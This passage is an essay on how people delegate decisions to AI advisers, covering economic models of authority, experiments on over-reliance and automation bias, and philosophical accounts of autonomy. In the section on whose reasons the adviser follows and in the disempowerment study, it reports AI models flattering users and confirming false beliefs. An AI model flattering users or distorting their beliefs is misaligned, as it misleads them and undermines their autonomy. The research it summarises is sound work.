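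How often she gets something she wouldn't have wanted depends on both the 76 per cent and what Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In a simple version of their model, congruence is the probability α that both parties prefer the same option. If α is 0.9, then in a tenth of the 76 per cent, or 7.6 per cent of all cases, the adviser's choice differs from the one she would have made with full information. An adviser with a lot of real authority can therefore do little damage if its preferences closely match hers.

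So far the amount of checking has been fixed, but Aghion and Tirole let the person choose it. She checks until the burden of checking a little more equals the gain from it. That gain is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value of her best option and e is how often the adviser is informed, so it shrinks as the adviser is informed more often. Suppose α is 0.9, B is 1 and, for illustration, the burden of checking a share E of cases is E²/2. If the adviser is informed half the time, she checks 55 per cent of cases and the adviser decides 22.5 per cent. If it is informed 95 per cent of the time, she checks only 14.5 per cent and it decides 81 per cent. Her expected gain, after subtracting the burden of checking, rises from 0.60 to 0.87.

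She is therefore better off with the better adviser, even though her own sensible choices have left her with much less control. AI has empowered her in the sense that she gets better results, but she has also handed her decisions over to it.

Aghion and Tirole also discuss how overload and urgency reduce a superior's control without her choosing it. Directors who first see an annual report when it is finished usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. A person whose glasses suggest a remark in the middle of a meeting is in the same position.

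Several of the model's assumptions fit AI advisers badly. In the model, an adviser that has learned nothing says so. Chat assistants often answer anyway, so one that answers 95 per cent of questions may be right about far fewer, and accepting its proposals could then be worse than doing nothing. The model also assumes that the person knows how far the adviser's aims match her own, which is difficult if a company can change those aims without telling her. Finally, it treats all decisions as equally important, so it understates how much control a person keeps by checking the most important 20 per cent of cases.

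The person may also have more influence than the formula allows, even when she hasn't checked. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one of the plausible options would harm her. If the adviser can show her verifiable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until it has ruled that option out. A user does something similar when she won't accept a legal claim from her assistant without a link to the statute. The formula also assumes that people accept advice exactly when it makes sense to, but experiments with AI advice suggest that they often don't.

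### Why an employer might let the human decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted this model to an organisation that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI. In one example, the driver of a partly self-driving lorry may want to go through a friend's town for lunch, a route his employer would not choose, but he may also cope better than the AI with unusual roadworks.

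In one model, the AI finds the employer's best option with a probability that everyone knows, and it costs nothing to run. The employee has to make an effort to find out what the options are worth. Whoever has the final say acts on their own information if they have any, and otherwise accepts what the other reports. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". He tries harder if he has the final say, because his work then counts whenever it succeeds.

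The table applies their formulas to an example. The employee's favourite option gives the employer 90 per cent of what the employer's own favourite would, and the employer's favourite gives the employee half of what the employee's own favourite would. The employee's effort is the probability that he finds out what the options are worth, and its cost to him is half its square. Value is the employer's expected gain as a percentage of the best possible gain.

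| How often the AI finds the best option | Effort if the employee decides | Value if the employee decides | Effort if the AI decides | Value if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 75% | 80 | 50% | 72.5 |
| 90% | 55% | 90 | 10% | 90.9 |
| Always | 50% | 95 | 0% | 100 |

If the AI succeeds half the time, the employer does better by letting the employee decide, even though the employee will sometimes choose the route through his friend's town. Formal authority greatly affects real authority here. The employee's own findings determine the choice in 75 per cent of cases if he has the final say, but in only 25 per cent if the AI has it.

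The employer in this example would do better still without the AI, because the employee tries less when he can fall back on it. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may deliberately choose a less reliable AI than it could have, to keep its employees working. It might even choose a biased one, which they call antagonistic AI. This recommends options that the employee particularly dislikes, so that he tries to find a better one himself. For the lorry driver, that could be a system that always proposed the dullest road.

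The result that having no AI is best depends heavily on the numbers. The employee in the table always finds out what the options are worth when working alone, so an AI can hardly help. If he cared half as much about getting his own way, he would find out only half the time on his own, and the employer's value would be 45. Adding the AI that succeeds half the time would raise that value to 65 if the employee still made the decision. Letting him decide would still be better than giving the AI the final say, but making the AI worse would no longer help.

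The model assumes that only the choice itself motivates employees, but employers could also pay them for careful checking or audit their decisions. It covers a single decision, so nobody gains or loses skill over time. The AI always picks what the employer wants unless it is deliberately biased, and the company that supplies it has no stake in the choice. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether real employees respond this way.

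Even if all the model's assumptions hold, employees have little security. The employer lets the employee decide because the employee's effort is useful, but in the table this arrangement is no longer worthwhile when the AI finds the best option 90 per cent of the time. In Pettit's terms, the employee has the final say only at his employer's discretion.

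## How people rely on AI advice

A doctor may accept an AI system's wrong diagnosis in a case she would have got right alone, or she may ignore a correct one. Researchers can measure how often people make each mistake by giving them advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People rely on an AI system when they act on its output. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct output and rejects wrong output. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions on AI advice, measures over-reliance as the chance that people rely on the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as the chance that they don't rely on it when it is right. The same person can do both. For example, a driver might follow her navigation app down a flooded road and later ignore its correct warning about a traffic jam.

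Psychologists studied over-reliance long before chat assistants existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The bias leads to errors of commission, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false alarm, and errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no alarm went off. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of this research that both experts and beginners show the bias, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

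In an experiment described in the same review, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

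People can also be too suspicious of machines. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would serve them better than a human judge. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people doing structured tasks often preferred an algorithm's judgement to another person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Both can be true if people expect a lot of machines and lose confidence when they see one fail. Users of a chat assistant may not lose confidence this way, because usually nobody tells them when an answer is wrong.

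### Why frequent agreement proves little

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Anna accepts the 90 right answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Ben accepts 81 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. Both follow the assistant 90 times, but Anna judges every answer correctly, while Ben accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate of 90 per cent, so his employer learns nothing from his approval about whether an answer is correct.

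The important measure is therefore the gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones. Anna's gap is 100 percentage points and Ben's is zero. A company can't calculate this gap from its usage logs alone, because they record which answers people accepted but not which were right. Experimenters solve this problem by planting the errors themselves.

### An assistant that was right or wrong at random

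Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with 1,372 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, though many people first think of 100.

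Participants with an assistant could open a chat window and consult ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Nobody had to open the chat or use its answers.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. The others solved 71.0 per cent when the assistant was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, although they opened the chat on only a little over half of the puzzles. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 in the group without an assistant. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant.

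In Study 2, everyone had the assistant except on one randomly placed puzzle, and 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on the unassisted puzzle from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the same limit, participants who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3 per cent of puzzles when the assistant's answer was right, which was more than people solved alone with no limit. When its answer was wrong, they solved 12.1 per cent, which was less than people solved alone under the limit.

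In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw from the assistant, compared with 20.0 per cent among participants without rewards or feedback. They also followed right answers slightly more often. People who learned of the errors became more selective instead of abandoning the assistant, so this is not algorithm aversion.

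The table gives the follow rates in all three studies, counting only puzzles on which the participant opened the chat.

| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
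| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People were only slightly better than Ben at telling right answers from wrong ones, except in the group with rewards and feedback. The difference between the two conditions in Study 2 was not statistically significant, so the negative gap under time pressure doesn't mean that hurried people prefer wrong answers.

Accounts of these experiments differ on how often people followed wrong answers. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw says over 80 per cent of the time, while a report by Ars Technica, quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives 73.2 per cent. The paper gives 79.8 per cent for Study 1 and 73.2 per cent for all the studies combined, including participants whom rewards and feedback had made more careful. Both percentages cover only puzzles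 on which people opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer. In Study 1, people opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all such puzzles.

### What the follow rates leave out

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny, and they count every time a participant followed a wrong answer as an instance. But they observed only participants' answers, not how hard they thought. The planted errors were also mistakes that people tend to make anyway, so some participants who followed a wrong answer would have given it without the assistant.

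Dahl measures power as the difference an influence makes to the probability of an action, which helps to correct for this. People without the assistant got 54.2 per cent of the puzzles wrong. Among those who opened the chat, 79.8 per cent gave the tempting wrong answer after the assistant did. If they would have done as well alone as the people without the assistant, at most 54.2 per cent of them would have given that answer unaided, so the assistant's power to produce this mistake was at least 0.26. That is much less than 0.80 but still considerable. It would be smaller if people tended to open the chat for the puzzles they found hardest.

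The setting was also artificial. The assistant was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current assistant would be on puzzles like these, and participants had little at stake. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments were a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map of how people use AI. Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed them less often. The average rate at which people followed the assistant may therefore describe few actual users.

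Many everyday requests don't have a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of over-reliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with correct and incorrect options. The woman who asked for a letter to her landlord could have sent any of several reasonable letters, and there is no agreed way to decide whether she relied too much on the one she got.

People can also respond to a hard question by admitting that they don't know, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them. In the first experiment, people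 without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, and people who could consult it 6 per cent.

In another of the experiments, people without AI answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100. With AI they answered only 10 per cent correctly, but their confidence rose to 75.9. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried showing people the advice without being asked, as search engines now do with AI summaries. People then declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without AI. The questions were deliberately hard for the model, and some newer models got most of them right. But the experiments suggest that a ready answer, even an unrequested one, can make people forget that they had no idea a moment ago.

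### How accurate a person and an assistant are together

We can combine the follow rates to calculate how often a person who consults an assistant will be right. Let *a* be the share of questions the assistant gets right, *R* the share of its right answers that she follows, and *W* the share of its wrong answers that she follows. Let *s* be her own accuracy once she has rejected a wrong answer. If each question has exactly one right answer, she is always wrong when she rejects a right one. Her accuracy with the assistant is therefore:

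*a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*) × *s*

The first term covers the right answers she accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers she corrects. In Study 1, *R* was 0.927 and *W* was 0.798. Across all of Shaw and Nave's studies, when the AI was wrong, people rejected its answer 26.8 per cent of the time and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, so *s* was 19.7 divided by 26.8, or about 0.735. This is well above the 45.8 per cent of answers that people got right unaided, presumably because many of those who reject a wrong answer have already worked out the right one.

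The table applies these numbers to assistants of different quality.

| Assistant's accuracy | Person alone | Person with assistant | Accepting every answer | Share of answers that come from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.8% | 53.8% | 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 45.8% | 84.9% | 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 45.8% | 91.9% | 99% | 93% |

With the assistant that is right half the time, the person scores almost 4 points higher by using her own judgement than by accepting every answer. With the assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, using her judgement lowers her score by 5 points. Out of 1,000 questions, she would reject about 20 of the 100 wrong answers, but also about 66 of the 900 right ones. With the assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time, she would reject 2 wrong answers and 72 right ones.

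Someone with these follow rates would get more answers right by always accepting the advice of an assistant that is correct more than about 67 per cent of the time. For the group in Study 3 that received rewards and feedback, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent. So always deferring can be sensible even for people who are trying hard, if they know how accurate the assistant is and care only about the number of correct answers.

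The formula holds the follow rates fixed, but people would probably check a better assistant less, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and reveals any error. At 50 per cent accuracy, a user finds an error for every four minutes of checking, on average. At 90 per cent she needs 20 minutes, and at 99 per cent more than three hours. Few people would keep checking for long, and as they stop, the assistant's real authority (its effective control over their decisions) grows.

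This matters because some errors are more serious than others. She would make very few errors, but the 1 per cent might include a dangerous dose of a drug or a missed legal deadline. She could limit her checking to the answers that would do the most harm if wrong, provided she recognises them.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Shaw and Nave planted the errors their participants saw, but in many other experiments the AI systems made their own mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and expressed them as Hedges' *g*, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

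On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues call the first comparison human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy, so they found augmentation but not synergy on average.

People working with an AI did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both results using the same experimental design. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at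 a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

If they are right, people will find it harder to add anything as AI improves. AI systems have become far more capable since June 2023, so there are now more tasks that AI does better alone. Writing and other creative tasks may be different. In the meta-analysis, the average effect for tasks that involved creating something was positive (*g* = 0.19) and significantly higher than for decisions, but it was not significantly different from zero.

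More recent evidence on questions with definite answers points the same way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and people recruited online did on tests of knowledge, reading and spotting deception. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers could have added no more than 8.9 points to the model's score. Choosing by how confident each was added only 0.4 points, because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

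Xu and colleagues also selected questions where the model's confidence was low and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent. Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the model more often on questions it had got right. On questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

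### Doctors and consultants

Doctors have also had trouble using AI advice well, so the problem isn't limited to participants recruited online, who may not care much about quiz questions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review that summarises the trial, the median score was 76 per cent for doctors with the model and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently didn't use much of its potential. The trial doesn't show that the model could have replaced a doctor, though, because someone had already turned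 the patients into tidy written cases.

Researchers in Pakistan tested the effect of bad advice in a later trial, run between June and August 2025 and described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors six fictitious cases and the option of consulting GPT-4o. One randomly chosen group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions that included some with clinically significant errors inserted by the researchers. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

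All of these doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. We can't tell whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group, but it didn't make them immune. The trial also didn't measure how often such errors occur in real use. Together, the two trials suggest that doctors can rely too little on a good model and too much on a faulty one, as we would expect if they often can't tell the two apart.

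In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, these consultants worked faster and produced better work than those without it. But on a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond the model, they were less likely to reach the correct answer. The researchers call the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the boundary has moved, but users still can't see exactly where it lies.

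Steven Randazzo and colleagues later examined how consultants in this experiment had worked with GPT-4. They called consultants who divided the work between themselves and the model "centaurs". "Cyborgs" worked with the model throughout, questioning and revising its output. "Self-automators" handed over the whole task and made few changes to the result.

Like the woman who changed two sentences in her letter, self-automators could reject the model's work but contributed little to it. Cyborgs and centaurs had more chances to notice a mistake, though they would not necessarily have noticed it. The consultants chose their own way of working, so if one group produced better work, this might be because more capable people preferred that approach.

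### Remedies that researchers have tested

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's advice nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. This isn't surprising for chat assistants, which can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave a short rationale for both right and wrong answers.

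According to research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, explanations prevent blind acceptance of AI advice only when they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A tenant can check a legal claim in a minute if the advice links to the relevant statute, but three more paragraphs of legal argument only give her more to check. In an experiment on radiology cases, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of the advice had a large effect. Doctors who saw the model's standard output, or a list of possible diagnoses, were not significantly more accurate than doctors without advice.

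Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several such designs, which it calls cognitive forcing functions. One required participants to commit to their own answer first. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval therefore has little reason to adopt them. Shaw advises users to form their own answer before using AI to challenge or refine it, though his experiments with Nave didn't test this.

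Rewards for accuracy had mixed results. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 per cent. It hardly affected how often they declined to answer. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, the share of declined questions rose from 2 to 8 per cent among people with AI, compared with 41 per cent among people who faced the same stakes without it.

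Combining rewards with immediate feedback worked best in Shaw and Nave's third study, more than doubling the rate at which people rejected wrong answers. But these participants still solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the assistant was set to give wrong answers, compared with 64.2 per cent without an assistant. Participants received rewards and feedback together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

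Feedback is also the hardest part to reproduce outside a laboratory. An employer can pay for accuracy, but nobody can tell a user that her answer was wrong without knowing the right one. A doctor may find out whether she was right only weeks later, or never if the patient goes elsewhere. The woman who wrote to her landlord will learn whether he lowered the rent, but not whether another letter would have worked better.

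## When deferring to AI costs a person their autonomy

Suppose an AI assistant correctly tells a woman which of two jobs would suit her better, and she takes that job. Researchers who measure reliance on AI would call hers appropriate, because she followed correct advice. But she may still wonder whether she chose the job or merely accepted it. Her worry is about autonomy, and philosophers disagree about whether people can defer to another person's judgement, or to a machine's, without losing it.

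### Endorsement on reflection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One wishes he could resist the craving, while the other is content with it. In Frankfurt's view, the reluctant addict acts on a desire he doesn't identify with, so the action is less truly his. Two women who ask an AI assistant how to answer every message from their boyfriends could differ in the same way. Their chat histories might look identical, but one is glad of the help and the other wishes she could stop.

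Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and values and then accept them or try to change them. On this view, an autonomous person can choose to give up some freedom. Dworkin's example was Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas because he had decided beforehand that he didn't want the Sirens to lure him onto the rocks.

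Dworkin added that endorsement doesn't count if it results from manipulation or deception. This condition is hard to check for someone who does much of her thinking with an assistant, because she may well ask the assistant itself whether she relies on it too much.

Critics reply that people's second thoughts also come from influences such as their parents or advertising, and ask why second thoughts should be any more their own than first impulses. Nobody chooses all the influences on them, but some influences help a person reflect and others bypass reflection. Some cases will be unclear, such as when a man gradually picks up an assistant's opinions over months of conversations in which it gave him reasons. Still, we can say that people are autonomous to the extent that they govern their beliefs, values and actions by reasons they would endorse on reflection. They don't have to reflect each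 time, which would be impossible.

### The case for deferring

Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets this claim against the best-known reply, by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified, and answers that a legitimate authority performs a service for the people who follow it.

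Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his two main conditions. People must be likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. And on the matter in question, acting on the right reasons must be more important than deciding for oneself. Raz had laws and governments in mind, but his conditions also support an argument for deferring to AI:

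1. An authority is legitimate for a person's decision if it meets both conditions.
2. A good AI adviser meets both for some decisions.
3. Someone who defers because she understands this is acting on reasons she would endorse.
4. Deferring to AI can therefore be autonomous.

Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who wants to invest his savings for retirement but does not want to learn how investing works. He lets a trusted adviser, human or artificial, make most of the decisions and spends his time on things he finds more rewarding. He accepts that his investment skills will stay undeveloped, and he does not seem to have lost any autonomy.

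Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. A court's verdict works like this, since the losing party can't weigh the case again and ignore the ruling. This replacement is often what makes deference worthwhile, though it may sound like the surrender that Wolff objected to. In the calculations based on the puzzle experiments, people who second-guessed a highly accurate assistant did worse than they would have by accepting everything.

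Quigley objects that people are likely to get better results if they obey the state out of automatic habit, which they can break when something seems wrong, than if they defer to it fully. The same seems true of AI. A driver can follow her navigation app without thinking and still stop at a flooded road. This habit takes little effort and leaves her able to use her own judgement, but it only helps with errors she can notice.

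### Whether the user can tell that the adviser is better

Raz held that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. Otherwise, he wrote, their belief in the authority is "haphazard", even if it happens to be a good one to follow.

Placani doubts that people can know this. One of her objections is that Raz's first condition gives someone reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, which is different from reason to believe that it is. The difference matters for a state that claims a right to obedience, but less for an AI adviser. Theodore needs a good reason to follow the investment advice, but he doesn't need to believe that the software has any right to command him.

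Her objection about vagueness is more serious for AI. To judge whether an authority improves our decisions, we need some idea of what makes a decision better. With a navigation app this is easy, because the driver arrives on time or doesn't, and she can compare dozens of journeys. A woman who asks an AI whether to leave her husband sees only one outcome. She and her friends may never agree on whether it was a good one, and she can't find out what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

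An assistant's good record on driving directions or tax forms gives a user little evidence about its advice on marriage. She has to judge its reliability on each kind of question separately, and perhaps again after the company updates the model. Premise 2 is plausible for many decisions, but often the user can't tell which ones. Premise 3 then fails, because she isn't deferring for reasons she understands.

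### Whose reasons the adviser follows

Placani also describes Raz's requirement that authorities base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people who follow them. Her example is a yacht club board that bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about toys still wants the club to run well, so the board can claim to act on the member's reasons. It could not claim this if it had banned the toys because a rival leisure park had paid it to.

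An assistant could fail this requirement by serving its maker's interests or by indulging the user's wish for approval. The second failure is easier to overlook because the user enjoys the approval. For example, a woman who has quarreled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, but what she has reason to do depends on what happened and how much she values her sister.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports controlled experiments on this kind of flattery. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. The experiments measured whether people intended to repair the relationship, not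 whether they did. But the results suggest that people can't judge by their own satisfaction whether an adviser is following their reasons.

Even an adviser without this fault may not preserve autonomy, because the reasons that apply to a person can differ from the reasons she would endorse. A smoker arguably has reason to quit whether or not she cares about her health. If she quit because an adviser told her to, she might act more in line with the reasons that apply to her while rejecting all of them. The argument therefore supports its conclusion only if the adviser follows reasons its user would accept on reflection.

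### Choices people should make themselves

Raz's second condition allows that some choices should stay with the person, however good the adviser. A letter asking a landlord to lower the rent succeeds if the rent comes down, whoever wrote it. But a sister who receives an apology wants to know what the sender thinks, and even a perfect apology written by an assistant won't show her that unless the sender means it.

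Erler and Müller think the same about moral choices. Someone who always deferred to a moral adviser on serious questions, and could only repeat its explanations when asked to justify herself, would have failed to develop an important part of herself as a person.

Placani argues that the value of getting a decision right and the value of making it oneself may have no common measure. Suppose an assistant chose suitable careers for 80 per cent of people, and people chose suitable ones for themselves 60 per cent of the time. We couldn't tell from the 20-point difference alone whether someone should defer to the assistant. This doesn't make deferring wrong, but it means we can't always use Raz's second condition to decide whether to defer.

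### An adviser that answers and one that asks

Erler and Müller compare two designs for an artificial moral adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu (2018) proposed one that works out what the user's stated values imply, using far more information than she could process. Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed one that questions the user as Socrates would, so that she reasons more carefully and reaches her own conclusion.

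Suppose a woman is deciding whether her mother should move into a care home. She tells the first adviser that she cares most about her mother's safety and about sharing the work fairly with her brother. It compares the homes, the risk of a fall and everyone's working hours, and recommends a nearby one. The second adviser notices that she hasn't mentioned what her mother wants and asks about it. It also asks whether she would accept the same arrangement for herself in 30 years.

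The adviser that applies her values fits Raz's argument better, because it does something she can't do well and bases its advice on reasons she gave it. But people state their values carelessly. If she would have put her mother's wishes first after some thought, the adviser will apply the wrong values. The questioning adviser helps her reflect, as Dworkin's account requires, but it takes longer and leaves her to do the difficult calculations.

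Questions can also steer people. "Would you forgive yourself if she fell?" favors moving her, while "Would she forgive you for moving her?" favors leaving her where she is. Both are reasonable questions, and whoever designs the AI adviser influences which one it asks. Users may find it easier to resist a recommendation than a conclusion they believe they reached alone.

She might do best with questions while her values are unsettled and with recommendations once she knows what she wants. Erler and Müller note that she can also ask for a recommendation, examine the reasons for it and overrule it. Philosophers can't establish whether people do this with the assistants they have by comparing designs, because that is a question about behaviour.

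### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of such behaviour so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, conducted the study and used its own models to rate the conversations. Outsiders don't have the same access to the data, but the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could apply them elsewhere.

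They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

- **Beliefs.** An assistant leads her to think that the forest is only degraded scrubland.
- **Value judgements.** She cares about the forest, but the conversation unconsciously pressures her into the view that economic needs should come first.
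- **Actions.** She is short of time, so she has the assistant draft her public comment, and it doesn't reflect her position.

The parts of this definition about values and actions are close to Dworkin's idea of autonomy. The part about beliefs covers more, since someone with a false belief may still act on values she endorses. Under this definition, deference alone doesn't count as disempowerment. Theodore, for example, would count as disempowered only if his adviser misled him or invested his money against his values.

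A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the study mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. It compares this potential to that of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how he understands his illness. She has the potential to disempower him even if she always acts in his interest.

One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each part of the definition. It rated the potential for false beliefs as severe if, for instance, the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, it gave a severe rating if the user systematically handed moral judgement to the assistant, and for actions, if she handed over many decisions in different areas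 of life.

The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary and, in the last column, from the paper.

| Part of the definition | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

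Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that there would be about 76,000 of them a day if assistants held 100 million conversations daily.

The ratings are less precise than they look in the table. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The screening also missed roughly a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe. We can be fairly confident that severe cases are rare, but not that one type is exactly three times as common as another.

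### Personal topics and willing users

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about personal topics. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle according to the paper, or about 9.5 per cent according to the chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5 or 6 per cent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations. Personal topics are also where users find it hardest to tell whether an adviser's judgment is better than their own.

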